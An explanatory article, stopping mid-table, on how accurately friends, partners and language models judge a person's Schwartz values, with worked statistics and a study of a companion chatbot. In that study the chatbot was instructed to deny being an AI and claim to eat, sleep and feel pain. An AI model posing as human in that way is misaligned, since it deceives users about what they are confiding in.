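# How accurately language models judge a person's values from conversation

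## What it means to judge someone's values accurately

A person's values are the broad goals they treat as important in life, such as security, achievement, or the welfare of family and friends. People constantly guess at one another's values, for example when they choose a flatmate or decide whom to lend money to, and psychologists have long studied how accurate these guesses are. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, can now use a conversation to rate how much a user cares about tradition, pleasure or power. How accurate such a rating is depends on what a value is, how it is measured, what the rating has to match, and which statistic expresses the match. Psychologists debated these questions well before chatbots existed, and in their vocabulary the target is the person whose values are rated and the judge is whoever rates them, human or machine.

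### Values, and things that look like values

Much current research starts from the theory of Shalom Schwartz, a psychologist at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem. In *Basic Human Values*, he defines values as desirable goals that hold across situations, differ in importance and serve as guiding principles in people's lives. Much of a typical chat transcript falls outside this definition.

A preference is narrower than a value. Someone who always takes the train instead of flying has a preference about travel, which could come from concern for the environment, fear of a crash, or a liking for legroom. Schwartz similarly distinguishes values from attitudes and norms, which usually concern particular actions, objects or situations. To infer a value from the preference, a judge has to decide which goal lies behind it, and one choice is rarely enough to tell.

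Beliefs are harder to distinguish from values, because Schwartz classes values as beliefs, specifically emotionally charged beliefs about what is worth striving for. An ordinary factual belief, such as "burglaries are going up round here", involves no ranking of goals. Two neighbours can both believe it while only one cares enough to buy an alarm.

Values also differ from personality traits. In *Value structure and priorities*, Skimina and Cieciuch (2017) describe traits as patterns of behaviour that other people can observe, and values as beliefs that people use to judge how desirable or important a behaviour is. A chronically untidy person may value order highly and feel ashamed of the mess, but an observer sees only the mess, so one would expect values to be harder to judge than traits. Even so, the friends, spouses and relatives in Skimina and Cieciuch's Polish sample agreed with the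 people they judged about as well on values as informants in an earlier study had on narrow personality traits. Some theorists consider values too subjective for anyone else to judge, which looks too strong given this result.

### The circle, the questionnaire and the centred score

Schwartz's original theory has ten values. The table lists them in their theoretical order, with the average importance that *Value Hierarchies across Cultures* (Schwartz and Bardi, 2001) reports for representative or nearly representative samples from 13 nations. Respondents used a scale from −1 ("opposed to my principles") to 7 ("of supreme importance"), and the averages are adjusted for national differences in how people use the scale.

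| Value | Goal | Average importance |
|---|---|---|
| Power | Status, and control over people and resources | 2.35 |
| Achievement | Success through competence, by society's standards | 3.85 |
| Hedonism | Pleasure for oneself | 3.73 |
| Stimulation | Excitement, novelty and challenge | 3.08 |
| Self-direction | Independent thought and action | 4.42 |
| Universalism | Tolerance and protection for all people and for nature | 4.42 |
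| Benevolence | The welfare of people one is close to | 4.72 |
| Tradition | Respect for the customs of one's culture or religion | 2.85 |
| Conformity | Restraint of impulses that would upset others or break rules | 4.19 |
| Security | Safety, harmony and stability | 4.38 |

The values form a circle, so security, at the bottom of the list, sits next to power, at the top. Neighbouring values are compatible because one action can serve both. Seeking a promotion, for example, can bring both success and authority. Values on opposite sides conflict, as when seeking novelty undermines old customs, or when working for one's own success leaves no time to help a friend in need. The two broad conflicts are between openness to change (self-direction, stimulation) and conservation (security, conformity, tradition), and between self-enhancement (power, achievement) and concern for others (universalism,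 benevolence). Hedonism falls between openness to change and self-enhancement.

The circle of values also helps measure how serious a judge's errors are. If voting for the left correlates most strongly with universalism and least with security, the theory predicts that the correlations for the other values will fall step by step in both directions around the circle between those two. An error therefore matters more the further it is from the correct value. A judge who mistakes tradition for its neighbor, conformity, will still make roughly correct predictions about the target, but one who mistakes it for stimulation will get nearly everything backwards. The borders between values are somewhat arbitrary. In *A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction*, Schwartz (2021) treats the circle as a continuum that researchers may divide as finely as they need. The refined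 version has 19 values and separates, for instance, personal security from the security of society.

Researchers mostly measure a person's values with the Portrait Values Questionnaire (PVQ). Its latest version has 57 one-sentence portraits of an imaginary person of the respondent's own gender. *An Empirical Comparison of Human Value Models* (2018) quotes one of them, "It is important to her to care for nature", which measures the part of universalism that concerns nature. The respondent marks how similar that person is to themselves, from 1 (not at all like me) to 6 (very much like me). The method is indirect because, according to Schwartz, people can recognise their own values in a comparison with someone else even if they have never put those values into abstract words. Researchers who study judges can easily use the same portraits, by asking a judge how similar the imaginary woman is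 to another person, such as Ana.

*Social Construction of the Value–Behavior Relation* (2019) describes a two-step scoring method. The researcher first averages the three items for each of the 19 values to get a raw score, then subtracts the person's average over the whole questionnaire to get a centred score. Suppose Ben gives the three personal-security items 4, 5 and 6, and averages 4.2 over all 57 items. His raw score is 5 and his centred score is 5 − 4.2 = +0.8. Carla also has a raw score of 5, but she gives nearly everything a 5 or a 6 and averages 5.3, so her centred score is 5 − 5.3 = −0.3. Ben therefore rates security higher than his other values on average, while Carla rates it slightly lower than hers.

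Researchers centre scores for two reasons. First, some people tend to tick high numbers. Second, most situations involve several values at once, so behaviour likely depends more on which value a person puts ahead of the others than on the raw importance of any one. *On being better than average in values* (2026) repeats this second argument from Schwartz's earlier work.

Borg and Bardi (2016) question centring in *Should ratings of the importance of personal values be centered?*, arguing that it discards a person's average rating, which can carry real information. Somebody who rates every value low may care little about guiding principles in general, and somebody who rates every value high may be more "value-guided" in everything. Centring also changes the results: in a meta-analysis they cite, the value power correlated −.57 with agreeableness in centred scores and only −.25 in raw ones.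 Both correlations are valid, but the centred one measures power relative to a person's other values. Centred scores seem the natural choice for judging what someone cares about *most*, but studies that use them measure something slightly different from studies that don't.

### What a judgement has to match

If a model fills in the PVQ on Ana's behalf, we need to decide what would make its answers correct. According to *The Accuracy of Personality Judgment*, a W. W. Norton textbook chapter by the psychologist David Funder, many psychologists avoided this question for about thirty years from the mid-1950s, because any answer seemed to pit one person's opinion against another's, with nobody entitled to decide. Funder proposes treating a judgement like a psychological test. No single check proves a test valid, but when several different checks agree, there is good, though never final, reason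 to trust it.

The most common check is self-other agreement, in which Ana fills in the questionnaire about herself and researchers compare her answers with the judge's. Ana has evidence no one else has, including all the things she wanted to do and never did. But a match shows only that the judge sees Ana as she sees herself, so if she flatters herself or lacks insight, a judge who matches her perfectly repeats her mistake. A judge can also match Ana without perceiving anything about her. Judges tend to credit others with their own values, which psychologists call assumed similarity, and this gives the right answer when judge and target happen to be alike, as friends and couples may be. Skimina and Cieciuch handled this by having every judge fill in a self-report as well, then computing the agreement that remained after statistically controlling for the judge's own values.

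Consensus is how closely several judges of the same person agree, and measuring it requires nothing from the person being judged. It matters because, as Allik, Borkenau and colleagues (2015) point out in *How are personality trait and profile agreement related?*, two judges who disagree about a person cannot both be right. But agreement doesn't make judges right. As the W. W. Norton chapter explains, judges who have only just met someone often agree because they share a stereotype, and they can agree while being largely wrong. This worry is, if anything, greater with language models, because two runs of one model are hardly independent, and two models that learned from much the same text may well have picked up the same stereotypes.

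A behavioural criterion tests a judgement against what the target does instead of what people say. If a judge thinks Ana is conscientious and she then turns up on time for three semesters, the judgement has passed a test that a shared stereotype could not have influenced. But behaviour is ambiguous evidence of values, because one behaviour usually bears on several values at once. Schwartz (2023), in *Suggestions for the ESS core module from Shalom Schwartz*, uses churchgoing as an example. A person may attend out of tradition, to avoid the neighbours' gossip, or for the safety of a close community. Circumstances can also keep people from acting on their values, as when someone with small children loves risk but never takes any. So a failed prediction can mean that the judge misread the value, or that the person held it but something else outweighed it.

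### How a remark becomes a judgement

These checks measure whether a judge is right, but not how the judge reached the answer. To explain that, psychologists have mostly used a model from Egon Brunswik, who began with the perception of physical things. People can't see the height of a skyscraper directly, so they infer it from cues, such as the height of the buildings around it. The cues work like a lens between the hidden quantity and the estimate. *Brunswik's fundamental principle explained* (2026) describes judgement as weighting imperfect evidence, with estimates becoming more accurate as the judge's weights get closer to how informative each cue actually is.

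Each part of the lens is a correlation, as *Capturing judgement strategies in risk assessments with improved quality of clinical information* (2016) explains in a study of nurses. Cue validity is the correlation between a cue and the thing being judged. Cue use is the correlation between the same cue and the judge's estimates. Achievement is the correlation between the estimates and the truth.

Suppose we have chats from 200 people, along with their PVQ scores, and count how often each person mentions savings or insurance. If the count correlates .30 with people's own security scores, that is its validity. If it correlates .60 with the model's security ratings, the model relies on the cue far more than its validity justifies. A second cue, such as how often people ask "what happens if this goes wrong?", might have a validity of .30 and a use of zero, meaning the model ignores useful evidence.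 An achievement score alone would not distinguish these two errors. Researchers have run this kind of analysis on typed conversations between people. In *Consistency in personality trait judgments across online chatting and offline conversation* (2023), judges generally used fewer cues in online chat than in face-to-face conversation. That makes sense because online chat gave them no voice or face to judge from, and a text-only model never has either.

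The lens model takes the cues as given. Funder's Realistic Accuracy Model also explains how cues reach the judge. It has four steps: the target must do something relevant to the quality being judged, that information must be available to the judge, the judge must detect it, and the judge must use it correctly.

Ana asks a chatbot to help her write a letter turning down a job and types, "The other firm pays more, but I'd lie awake wondering whether it'll still exist next year."

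Her refusal is relevant to how much she values security only if people who prize security say or do such things more than other people. Here it probably is relevant, since plenty of applicants would take the money. If the firm had already filed for bankruptcy, almost anyone would have refused, and we would have learned almost nothing from her refusal. The W. W. Norton chapter makes the same point by noting that extraverts and introverts behave differently at a party, while nearly everyone on a bus just sits there.

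Whether the chatbot has access to the relevant facts is a separate matter. Ana could have asked it for a polite refusal without giving a reason, then explained everything to her sister on the phone, where the chatbot couldn't hear it.

Detecting a remark that reveals someone's values often isn't easy, even for a model that processes every word, because the remark can be a single clause in a request about something else. If the software condenses old messages to save space, the summary might read only "user declined a job offer", and the model would then rate the person's values without seeing that clause.

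Finally, the model has to use what it found. Ana weighed income against stability and chose stability, so the model could raise its estimate of how much she values security, but only modestly, because this is one decision about one firm. It could also misread the remark by taking her sleeplessness as a sign of an anxious temperament, which is a trait rather than a value, or by concluding that she has no ambition.

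A failure at any step ruins the judgement. If each step succeeded four times in five, independently of the others, only about 41% of remarks would pass all four (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). Funder adds that attempts to improve judges have traditionally concentrated on better reasoning, which helps only with the last step. The same is probably true of language models. A more capable model may detect and use more, but it can't recover what Ana told only her sister. A judge can help with the earlier steps by asking questions, or by being someone people feel free to talk to. People hold back around a touchy acquaintance, for example, who then learns less about them.

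### Why the statistic matters

Agreement, treated so far as one number, can be computed from the same ratings in at least two ways, and these can give quite different impressions of a judge.

*Accuracy in Judging Others' Personalities* (2020) distinguishes trait accuracy from profile accuracy. Trait accuracy is how well the model compares different people on a single value. For example, correlating 200 people's own security scores with the model's ratings of their security shows whether the model can tell who cares more about security. Profile accuracy is how well the model ranks the values of a single person, which can be tested by correlating that person's own scores on ten values with the model's ten ratings.

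Profile accuracy is closer to what most of us mean by knowing what someone cares about, but it has a serious weakness because people's priorities are so alike. Schwartz and Bardi compared samples from 63 nations and found benevolence at the top almost everywhere, with self-direction and universalism close behind and power consistently last. They report that 83% of their samples correlated at least .80 with the common ranking. These correlations are between group averages, and individuals stray further from the pattern. Still, a judge who has never met you would probably be right to guess that you care a lot about your friends and little about dominating people.

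In a simple example with four values, the average person rates benevolence 5, self-direction 5, security 4 and power 2. Ana rates them 5, 4, 5 and 2. Model A ignores the conversation and gives everyone the average profile. Model B uses what Ana wrote and gives her 4, 3, 5 and 3.

| | Benevolence | Self-direction | Security | Power | Correlation with Ana | Correlation after subtracting the average |
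|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average person | 5 | 5 | 4 | 2 | | |
| Ana | 5 | 4 | 5 | 2 | | |
| Model A | 5 | 5 | 4 | 2 | .83 | none |
| Model B | 4 | 3 | 5 | 3 | .74 | .82 |

The .83 correlation between Ana's ratings and Model A's is calculated from each rating's distance from the mean. Both sets of ratings average 4, so the distances are 1, 0, 1, −2 for Ana and 1, 1, 0, −2 for the model. Multiplying the distances pair by pair and adding the products gives 1 + 0 + 0 + 4 = 5. Squaring the distances and adding them gives 6 for each set. The correlation is therefore 5 divided by the square root of 6 × 6, or 5/6. Power, which everyone rates low, contributes 4 of the 5.

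Subtracting the average person's scores from each row shows how Ana differs from the average. Her differences are 0, −1, +1, 0, so she cares less than most people about self-direction and more about security. Model A's differences are all 0, so its estimate contains nothing specific to Ana and no correlation can be computed. Model B's differences are −1, −2, +1, +1, which are exaggerated and wrong about power but correlate .82 with Ana's. Model A has the higher raw correlation, but Model B is more useful to someone who wants to know about Ana.

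Lee Cronbach made essentially this criticism in the 1950s. He separated several things that a raw agreement score mixes together, including "elevation" (whether a judge's ratings run high or low overall) and "stereotype accuracy" (knowing the average profile). He proposed a remedy in the same papers, but instead of adopting it, researchers almost entirely gave up studying agreement between profiles for several decades. Allik and colleagues, following Funder and a co-author, describe this reaction as a panic.

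The current remedy is the Social Accuracy Model, associated with the psychologist Jeremy Biesanz, which splits a judge's accuracy into two parts. Normative accuracy, or typical-person accuracy, is how closely the judge's ratings follow the average profile. Distinctive accuracy is how closely they follow the target's own profile after accounting for the average. Kenny (2024), in *Glossary*, defines each as a prediction that controls for the other. *Who Did I Swipe On?* (2025), a study of online dating, uses the subtraction from the table. It subtracts the sample's average on each item from each person's self-report, then tests how well the average and the remainder predict the ratings.

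Typical-person accuracy is useful because a judge who didn't know, for example, that most people value their friends would make awful mistakes. The W. W. Norton chapter cites research in which people who understood what others are generally like had more social support and were more satisfied with life, while being good at spotting differences between people brought no such benefit. But typical-person accuracy shouldn't be presented as knowledge of an individual. A language model has learned from so much human writing that it could easily be excellent at judging the typical person, so it needs a correction for this more than most judges do.

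It also matters which average is subtracted. Schwartz and Bardi found that black African samples ranked conformity highest and self-direction unusually low, and that Ugandan students' ranking correlated only .57 with the worldwide student ranking. If the world average is subtracted, a model could seem to judge a Ugandan student well just by knowing the student's country. A similar problem remains when one value is correlated across many people. Model A would score nothing on that measure, since it gives everyone the same score, but a model that guessed people's ages could do fairly well on security, which Schwartz expects to matter more as people get older. In their work on personality traits, Allik and colleagues dealt with this by standardising scores within groups, which in two of their samples were defined by sex and by being under or over 30. They also show that mean trait agreement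 and mean profile agreement are identical once the averages for every trait and every person are removed and the spread is equalised, so the choice between the two methods matters because of the averages each one leaves in.

Some studies report weighted kappa instead of a correlation. Kappa asks whether the judge's ratings are the same as the target's, where a correlation only asks whether they rise and fall together. In the common version every miss costs its own square, so being three points off is nine times as bad as being one point off. One then compares the average cost with what it would be if the same ratings were paired up at random:

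weighted kappa = 1 − (average squared miss ÷ average squared miss under random pairing)

A kappa of 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. Suppose a judge gives Ana 6, 5, 6 and 3, each exactly one point too high. The correlation is a perfect 1, but the average squared miss is 1 and random pairing would give 4, so kappa is .75. Kappa is therefore lower than the correlation when a judge rates everything too high. Model A's average squared miss is 0.5, against 3 under random pairing, so its kappa is .83, the same as its correlation. Kappa corrects only for random pairing, so it doesn't remove what Model A gains from its knowledge of the average person.

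One more adjustment turns up often. Questionnaires are imprecise, and imprecision drags correlations towards zero even when the judge is right. If one knows how reliable both sets of scores are, on a scale from 0 to 1, one can estimate what the correlation would have been without the noise:

corrected correlation = observed correlation ÷ √(reliability of the target's scores × reliability of the judge's scores)

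For hedonism, Skimina and Cieciuch observed a correlation of .53 between self-reports and informants' reports, which had reliabilities of .65 and .71. Dividing .53 by the square root of the product of the reliabilities, about .68, corrects for measurement error and gives a correlation of .78.

Correcting for measurement error raises the correlation a lot. Without the correction, short questionnaires make judges look less accurate than they are. The 21-item PVQ has an average reliability of .57 for the ten values, so even a perfect judge whose own ratings contained no error could expect a correlation of only about .75 (the square root of .57). With the 57-item version, which has a reliability of .77, the ceiling rises to about .88. But the corrected figure describes a comparison between error-free scores, which nobody has. A chatbot that acts on its estimate of a person's values is using an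 estimate that contains error. Comparing one study's corrected figure with another's raw figure can also make the first judge look better only because of the correction.

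## How well friends, partners and relatives judge each other's values

A language model's accuracy score means little without a human score to compare it with. The obvious comparison is with the person's friends, partners and relatives, who have had years to notice what a chatbot must pick up from text. Some researchers doubted that even they could judge values accurately. *Human values and subjective well-being* (Dobewall, 2013) cites McAdams (1995), who suggested that people hold their values too privately for others to judge, and Hitlin and Piliavin (2004), who suggested that values are too subjective.

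Dobewall also describes two theories that make opposite predictions about whether values are easier to judge than traits. In the Five-Factor Theory of personality, traits are basic tendencies, and values are adaptations that develop as those tendencies interact with a person's environment. This theory predicts that values should be easier to judge, because adaptations are easier to see than basic tendencies. Schwartz's theory predicts that values should be harder to judge, because the same behaviour can serve several values, so an observer has to infer the motive.

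### What 210 Polish pairs agreed on

Skimina and Cieciuch ran the most detailed test. They recruited 422 people aged 15 to 88, nearly all in pairs who rated each other. About half were spouses or romantic partners, a quarter were friends, and most of the rest were siblings or a parent and child. Each person answered 48 PVQ items about themselves and then the same items about the other person. The researchers centred all the scores to compare priorities, then correlated the targets' self-ratings with the judges' ratings for each value.

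In the table, "agreement" is that raw correlation, and "corrected" is the estimate with measurement error removed. "Real similarity" compares the two people's self-ratings, while "assumed similarity" compares the judge's self-rating with the judge's rating of the target. The last column gives the agreement after controlling for the judge's own values.

| Value | Agreement | Corrected | Real similarity | Assumed similarity | Agreement, judge's values controlled |
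|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonism | .53 | .78 | .12 | .13 | .53 |
| Tradition | .51 | .63 | .15 | .20 | .50 |
| Power: resources | .49 | .64 | .17 | .19 | .48 |
| Security: personal | .41 | .56 | .11 | .20 | .40 |
| Conformity: rules | .41 | .51 | .13 | .19 | .40 |
| Universalism: concern for all people | .39 | .53 | .11 | .14 | .38 |
| Achievement | .38 | .57 | .14 | .16 | .37 |
| Benevolence: caring | .38 | .50 | .09 | .09 | .38 |
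| Self-direction: thought | .37 | .59 | .04 | .18 | .37 |
| Universalism: nature | .36 | .41 | .13 | .15 | .36 |
| Conformity: not upsetting people | .35 | .47 | −.03 | .01 | .36 |
| Stimulation | .34 | .55 | .16 | .16 | .32 |
| Power: dominance | .34 | .46 | .12 | .11 | .34 |
| Self-direction: action | .31 | .47 | .16 | .22 | .29 |
| Humility | .27 | .56 | .00 | .13 | .27 |
| Universalism: tolerance | .23 | .37 | .04 | .06 | .22 |
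| Security: societal | .21 | .34 | .05 | .09 | .22 |
| Benevolence: dependability | .20 | .29 | −.01 | .02 | .20 |
| Face (protecting one's public image) | .17 | .35 | .12 | .10 | .16 |
| **Broad groups** | | | | | |
| Conservation | .56 | .65 | .18 | .16 | .56 |
| Openness to change | .47 | .59 | .13 | .18 | .46 |
| Self-enhancement | .47 | .67 | .16 | .17 | .46 |
| Concern for others | .44 | .51 | .14 | .15 | .44 |

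The correlation between judges' ratings and self-ratings averaged .35 across the 19 values, which is lower than one might expect given that most of these pairs share a home or a childhood. If the scores follow a bell curve, a correlation of .35 means that, of two randomly chosen targets, the one whose judge gave the higher rating on a value also has the higher self-rating about 61% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The figure is 68% for hedonism, which had a correlation of .53, and 55% for face, which had a correlation of .17.

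Part of the shortfall comes from the questionnaire's imprecision. Corrected for this, agreement across the 19 values averages about .50. The correction can also change how the values rank. Raw agreement was higher for nature (.36) than for humility (.27). But the very short humility scale had reliabilities of only .48 and .49, so its corrected agreement is .27 ÷ √(.48 × .49) = .56. The nature scale had a reliability of .87 in both sets of ratings, so its corrected agreement is .36 ÷ .87 = .41. People may perceive humility better than concern for nature, but I wouldn't rely much on this comparison, because with reliabilities as low as humility's, a small error in either one changes the corrected figure a lot.

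The values near the top of the table tend to show in behavior that other people can easily see. Someone who lives for pleasure spends evenings and money on it, and a traditional person keeps the religious holidays. Dependability, at the bottom, is harder to explain. Its scales were reasonably reliable (.64 and .74), so measurement error doesn't explain the low agreement, and its corrected figure of .29 is the lowest of all 19. Perhaps judges had few differences to detect, because most people claim to be loyal friends; dependability ranked third in the self-ratings. The judge is also usually someone the target is loyal to, and may never see the target let anyone down.

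Agreement was higher for the four broad groups of values, from .44 to .56. Broad scores are more reliable because they average more items, and confusing neighbouring values such as conformity and tradition affects them less. The correlations also don't control for age or sex. The sample had such a wide age range that some of the .56 for conservation could come from judges knowing how old the target was.

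A correlation across people can't show whether judges rate a value too high or too low for everyone, so Skimina and Cieciuch also compared the average ratings. The two rankings of the 19 values correlated .95, and the top five values came in the same order. But the judges thought the targets cared more about power, and less about nature, than the targets themselves reported. The average centred score for dominance was −.95 in self-ratings and −.59 in judges' ratings; for nature, the scores were −.49 and −.75. Skimina and Cieciuch conclude from the similar rankings that the wish to look good distorts self-reports less than one might suppose. That seems a fair reading of the rankings, although most of the larger gaps were in the direction that made the targets look better in their own ratings. The judges may have been too kind as well, because the targets had recruited them and people tend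 to pick informants who like them. The similar rankings therefore don't rule out flattery in both sets of ratings.

The judges' ratings also reproduced Schwartz's circle, apart from a few neighbouring values that swapped places. This was the first test of the circle on ratings of other people. The match is limited evidence of insight into the people they rated, because a judge who believes that ambitious people like power and traditional people dislike novelty would probably produce much the same circle when rating strangers.

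### Values compared with personality traits

The Polish study had no trait ratings, but *A comparison of self-other agreement in personal values versus the Big Five* (Dobewall, Aavik and colleagues, 2014) compared ratings of values and traits. The Big Five are the traits in the Five-Factor Theory, namely neuroticism, extraversion, openness to experience, agreeableness and conscientiousness. Median agreement was .51 for these traits, .47 for the four broad groups of values, and .50 for six value factors specific to Estonian culture. After correction for measurement error, the reported medians were .68, .65 and .68 respectively. Values were no easier to judge than traits, and at most slightly harder, so neither theory's prediction was correct.

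The evidence is less clear for narrower values. According to Skimina and Cieciuch, Lee and colleagues (2009) found that agreement on the two main dimensions of the circle matched agreement on basic traits. Agreement on the ten separate values averaged .29, which was lower than agreement on narrow traits in the same study. Skimina and Cieciuch's own figure of .35 equals the average that Paunonen and Hong (2013) found for narrow traits, but the two studies used different samples and questionnaires. Lee and colleagues' comparison is better because the same people judged both values and traits, and it gives some support to Schwartz's view that motives are hard to read.

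McDonald and Letzring (2016), whose results Skimina and Cieciuch also report, asked people how visible values and traits are. Participants rated values as more visible, but they judged traits more accurately on individual questionnaire items. How visible a value seems is evidently a poor guide to how accurately people judge it. For example, participants considered achievement one of the most visible values, but it was not among the values with the highest agreement in either study.

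Skimina and Cieciuch also suggest that observers may judge how much a person values achievement better than the person does. Low agreement would then reflect errors in the self-ratings. Agreement alone can't show whose ratings are more accurate, but comparing them with behaviour might, and researchers have tried using informants' value ratings to predict students' grades. Dobewall and Aavik (2016) found informants' ratings as stable over time as people's ratings of their own values, which is some evidence that informants' views are more than passing impressions.

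### Judges who describe themselves

Some of this agreement could come from assumed similarity instead of insight. Carla, for example, might value tradition, assume her husband does too, and be right only because they married within the same faith.

The usual remedy is a partial correlation, which estimates how well two sets of scores would agree among judges who all had the same values themselves:

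controlled agreement = (agreement − real similarity × assumed similarity) ÷ √((1 − real similarity²) × (1 − assumed similarity²))

For self-direction of action, the Polish figures give a corrected agreement of (.31 − .16 × .22) ÷ √((1 − .16²) × (1 − .22²)), or .275 ÷ .963, which is .29. The product in the numerator corrects for projection, which produces agreement only when judges both assume that the other person is like them and really are like that person. If assumed and actual similarity were both .60, an agreement of .40 would shrink to (.40 − .36) ÷ .64, or about .06. In the Polish pairs both similarities were small, averaging about .10 and .13, and the correction lowered agreement by no more than .02 for any value.

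The correction can remove too much. Carla may know that her husband goes to Mass because he wants to, but the formula still discounts her rating to the extent that it matches her own values. Skimina and Cieciuch think that their judges mostly recognised real similarities, since assumed similarity was about as large as real similarity. Assumed similarity was noticeably larger for a few values, such as self-direction of thought (.18 against .04). Judges always rated themselves first, so their own answers were fresh in their minds.

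Studies of personality traits suggest that projection can be much stronger than this. In *Agreement and Similarity in Self-Other Perceptions of Moral Character*, well-acquainted pairs projected their own moral character onto each other to a moderately high degree, but still judged each other's character reasonably well once the researchers controlled for similarity. Much of this work uses the HEXACO model, whose six broad traits include honesty-humility (being sincere, fair and modest). *Assumed similarity in personality within intimate relationships* found that participants in Denmark and China assumed more similarity with their partners in honesty-humility than in traits such as emotionality. In PsyPost's *Honesty and openness are the primary personality traits that long-term couples share*, psychologist Kibeom Lee explains that friends and partners do resemble each other in honesty-humility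 and openness to experience, but often overestimate the resemblance.

One theory holds that people assume others are like themselves when they lack information about them. Thielmann, Hilbig and Zettler (2020) tested this in nine studies of strangers, reported in *Seeing Me, Seeing You*. If the theory were right, judges who knew almost nothing about a stranger should have assumed that the stranger resembled them on every trait. They did so consistently only for honesty-humility and, more weakly, openness, the two HEXACO traits most closely related to personal values. Across these and earlier studies, self-ratings and ratings of others correlated on average at .42 for honesty-humility, .29 for openness and no more than .12 for the other four traits. Thielmann and colleagues conclude that people assume others share the qualities most central to their own identity. Lee and colleagues had earlier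 proposed that people *want* others to share their values.

Later work has found the same tendency in judgments of people's willingness to benefit at others' expense and to justify doing so. Tan, Hilbig and colleagues (2025), in *Strangers in the dark*, asked 702 people to rate themselves and then an imagined stranger. The two ratings correlated .40. When another 325 people each rated a stranger in a randomly chosen photograph, the correlation with their self-ratings was .34. Because the photographs were chosen at random, real similarity can hardly explain that correlation. Shared sex can hardly explain it either, since the correlation was .37 when judge and stranger were of different sexes and .30 when they were of the same sex.

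Some of these results may arise because kind people rate everybody kindly, which would make their ratings of others resemble their ratings of themselves on any flattering trait. In *Trait-Specificity Versus Global Positivity*, Thielmann, Rau and Locke (2023) had 2,287 people rate the owners of ten Facebook profiles, then corrected for each judge's general tendency to see people favourably. Assumed similarity in agreeableness disappeared, falling from .17 to −.03. In honesty-humility it fell only from .19 to .14, but with a longer self-report questionnaire it was .08 before the correction and .05 after. A second study, in which 3,563 people watched videos of strangers, gave clearer support for the connection with values. Judges assumed more similarity on traits that had more to do with values, even after allowing for how desirable each trait was. So the effect seems real, though smaller than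 the uncorrected figures suggest.

Centring may partly explain the low figures from Poland, because it removes the effect of a judge's habit of rating everything highly. The Polish judges also knew the people they were rating. Assuming that a stranger is about as honest as oneself may be quite different from assuming that one's husband also ranks security above pleasure.

When 200 people each judge someone's values, a researcher can control for the judges' own values because they vary. This isn't possible when a single language model rates 200 people, because it has at most one set of default answers. A pull towards those defaults would add much the same error to everyone's ratings. That would barely affect a correlation across people on one value, but it could badly distort how the model ranks one person's values.

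### Strangers who say what matters to them

At the start of a first conversation, a chatbot's position is closer to a stranger's than to a spouse's. A stranger can still learn a good deal from what a person volunteers. In *Information quality in personality judgment*, Beer and Brooks (2011) put 344 students who didn't know each other into small groups, where they rated one another. Depending on the condition, each student told the group either three things that were very important to them in life or three facts that set them apart from other people.

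The students believed that hearing about values told them more about someone's personality, but neither kind of disclosure led to clearly more accurate judgments overall than the other, though results differed for some traits. Beer and Brooks measured accuracy on personality traits, so their experiment doesn't show whether hearing about someone's values helps a listener judge those *values*, where one would expect it to be more useful. They also compared the two kinds of disclosure only with each other, so the experiment can't show how much either improves accuracy over no disclosure.

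A likely reason for the result is that people state such similar priorities. If most of the students named their family, friends and health, their listeners would have learned what students are generally like but little about the speaker. Distinctive facts differ from person to person by design, even if their bearing on personality is less obvious. Similarly, a user who tells a chatbot that family means everything to her may well mean it, but so would most other users. The model would learn more from what she is prepared to give up for her family.

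## A month of casual chat with a companion chatbot

The students in Beer and Brooks's experiment heard only three statements from each person. Somebody who talks to a companion chatbot for weeks tells it far more, mostly about ordinary things such as work, food and friends. Yun, Su and Wang (*AI and My Values*, 2026) studied whether a language model can judge people's values from this kind of talk. Twenty people chatted with a bot for several weeks, and a model then filled in the 57-item PVQ for each of them. The researchers mainly wanted to know how people would react to the result, and they offer their accuracy figures only as descriptive benchmarks. The figures are still worth examining because they come from a version of the questionnaire that Skimina and Cieciuch gave to their Polish pairs.

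### How the model filled in the questionnaire

Yun and colleagues recruited the participants through their own networks. They were in their twenties, with an average age of 23, and came from North America, Europe and Asia. As a group, they used 15 different cultural terms to describe themselves. Each answered the PVQ about themselves and was told to describe who they are, not who they would like to be.

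They also had to chat with a bot called Day at least eight times, for at least five minutes each time. On average, they sent 159 messages over 24 days and spent 3.3 hours chatting, well over the required 40 minutes. One person finished in a week while another took more than seven weeks, and the number of messages ranged from 70 to 249.

Day ran on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. Its instructions were to behave like a good friend, deny being an AI, claim that it ate, slept and felt pain, and answer in one to three sentences in whatever language the person used. The instructions didn't mention values, so the researchers describe the values as emerging organically from the conversation.

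At the start of each session, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro read the person's earlier messages and wrote a strategy, which the software added to the instructions for the chatbot, Day. One version of the strategy prompt asked for the person's core motivations, fears and values, and the other asked for parts of the person's life that the chats had not yet covered. Day didn't interview anyone about their values, but it steered the conversation more than a bot that waits for requests. A companion study, *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (Yun, Taranova and Wang, 2026), describes control of such conversations as shifting back and forth between the person and the bot.

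Gemini 2.5 Pro then did the judging. For each of the 57 items, it received the conversation history and an instruction to answer as if it were the user. It had to produce a reply in the user's voice, a score from 1 to 6, a confidence level, and the evidence from the chats. It had no "no data" option, so it gave a score even when the subject had never come up. The researchers then scored and centred these answers in the usual way.

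Both models date from 2025. Newer ones would probably infer more from the same chats, but they would have no more evidence about subjects a person never discussed.

### Better than blind guessing

On average, the model gave exactly the person's own answer on 30.1% of the items and came within one point on 63.6%. Both figures are clearly better than chance. Two numbers picked at random from 1 to 6 would match 17% of the time and be at most one point apart 44% of the time.

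But random ticking is a very weak baseline, because real answers bunch together. For instance, most people say that forming their own views is important to them, so a judge who answered 5 for everyone would usually be close. The results for individual values show how misleading this closeness can be. In the table, "reliability" is how consistently the three items for a value go together, first in people's own answers and then in the model's.

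| Value | Exact match | Within one point | Weighted kappa | Reliability, people | Reliability, model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humility | 28.6% | 58.7% | .48 | .64 | .53 |
| Achievement | 46.0% | 79.4% | .41 | .76 | .56 |
| Conformity: not upsetting people | 30.2% | 57.1% | .37 | .72 | .88 |
| Stimulation | 34.9% | 61.9% | .37 | .88 | .78 |
| Universalism: concern for all people | 27.0% | 57.1% | .35 | .76 | .90 |
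| Benevolence: caring | 47.6% | 76.2% | .33 | .65 | .80 |
| Hedonism | 27.0% | 65.1% | .33 | .80 | .79 |
| Self-direction: action | 42.9% | 73.0% | .32 | .36 | .59 |
| Security: personal | 23.8% | 58.7% | .31 | .72 | .38 |
| Universalism: nature | 36.5% | 69.8% | .26 | .73 | .84 |
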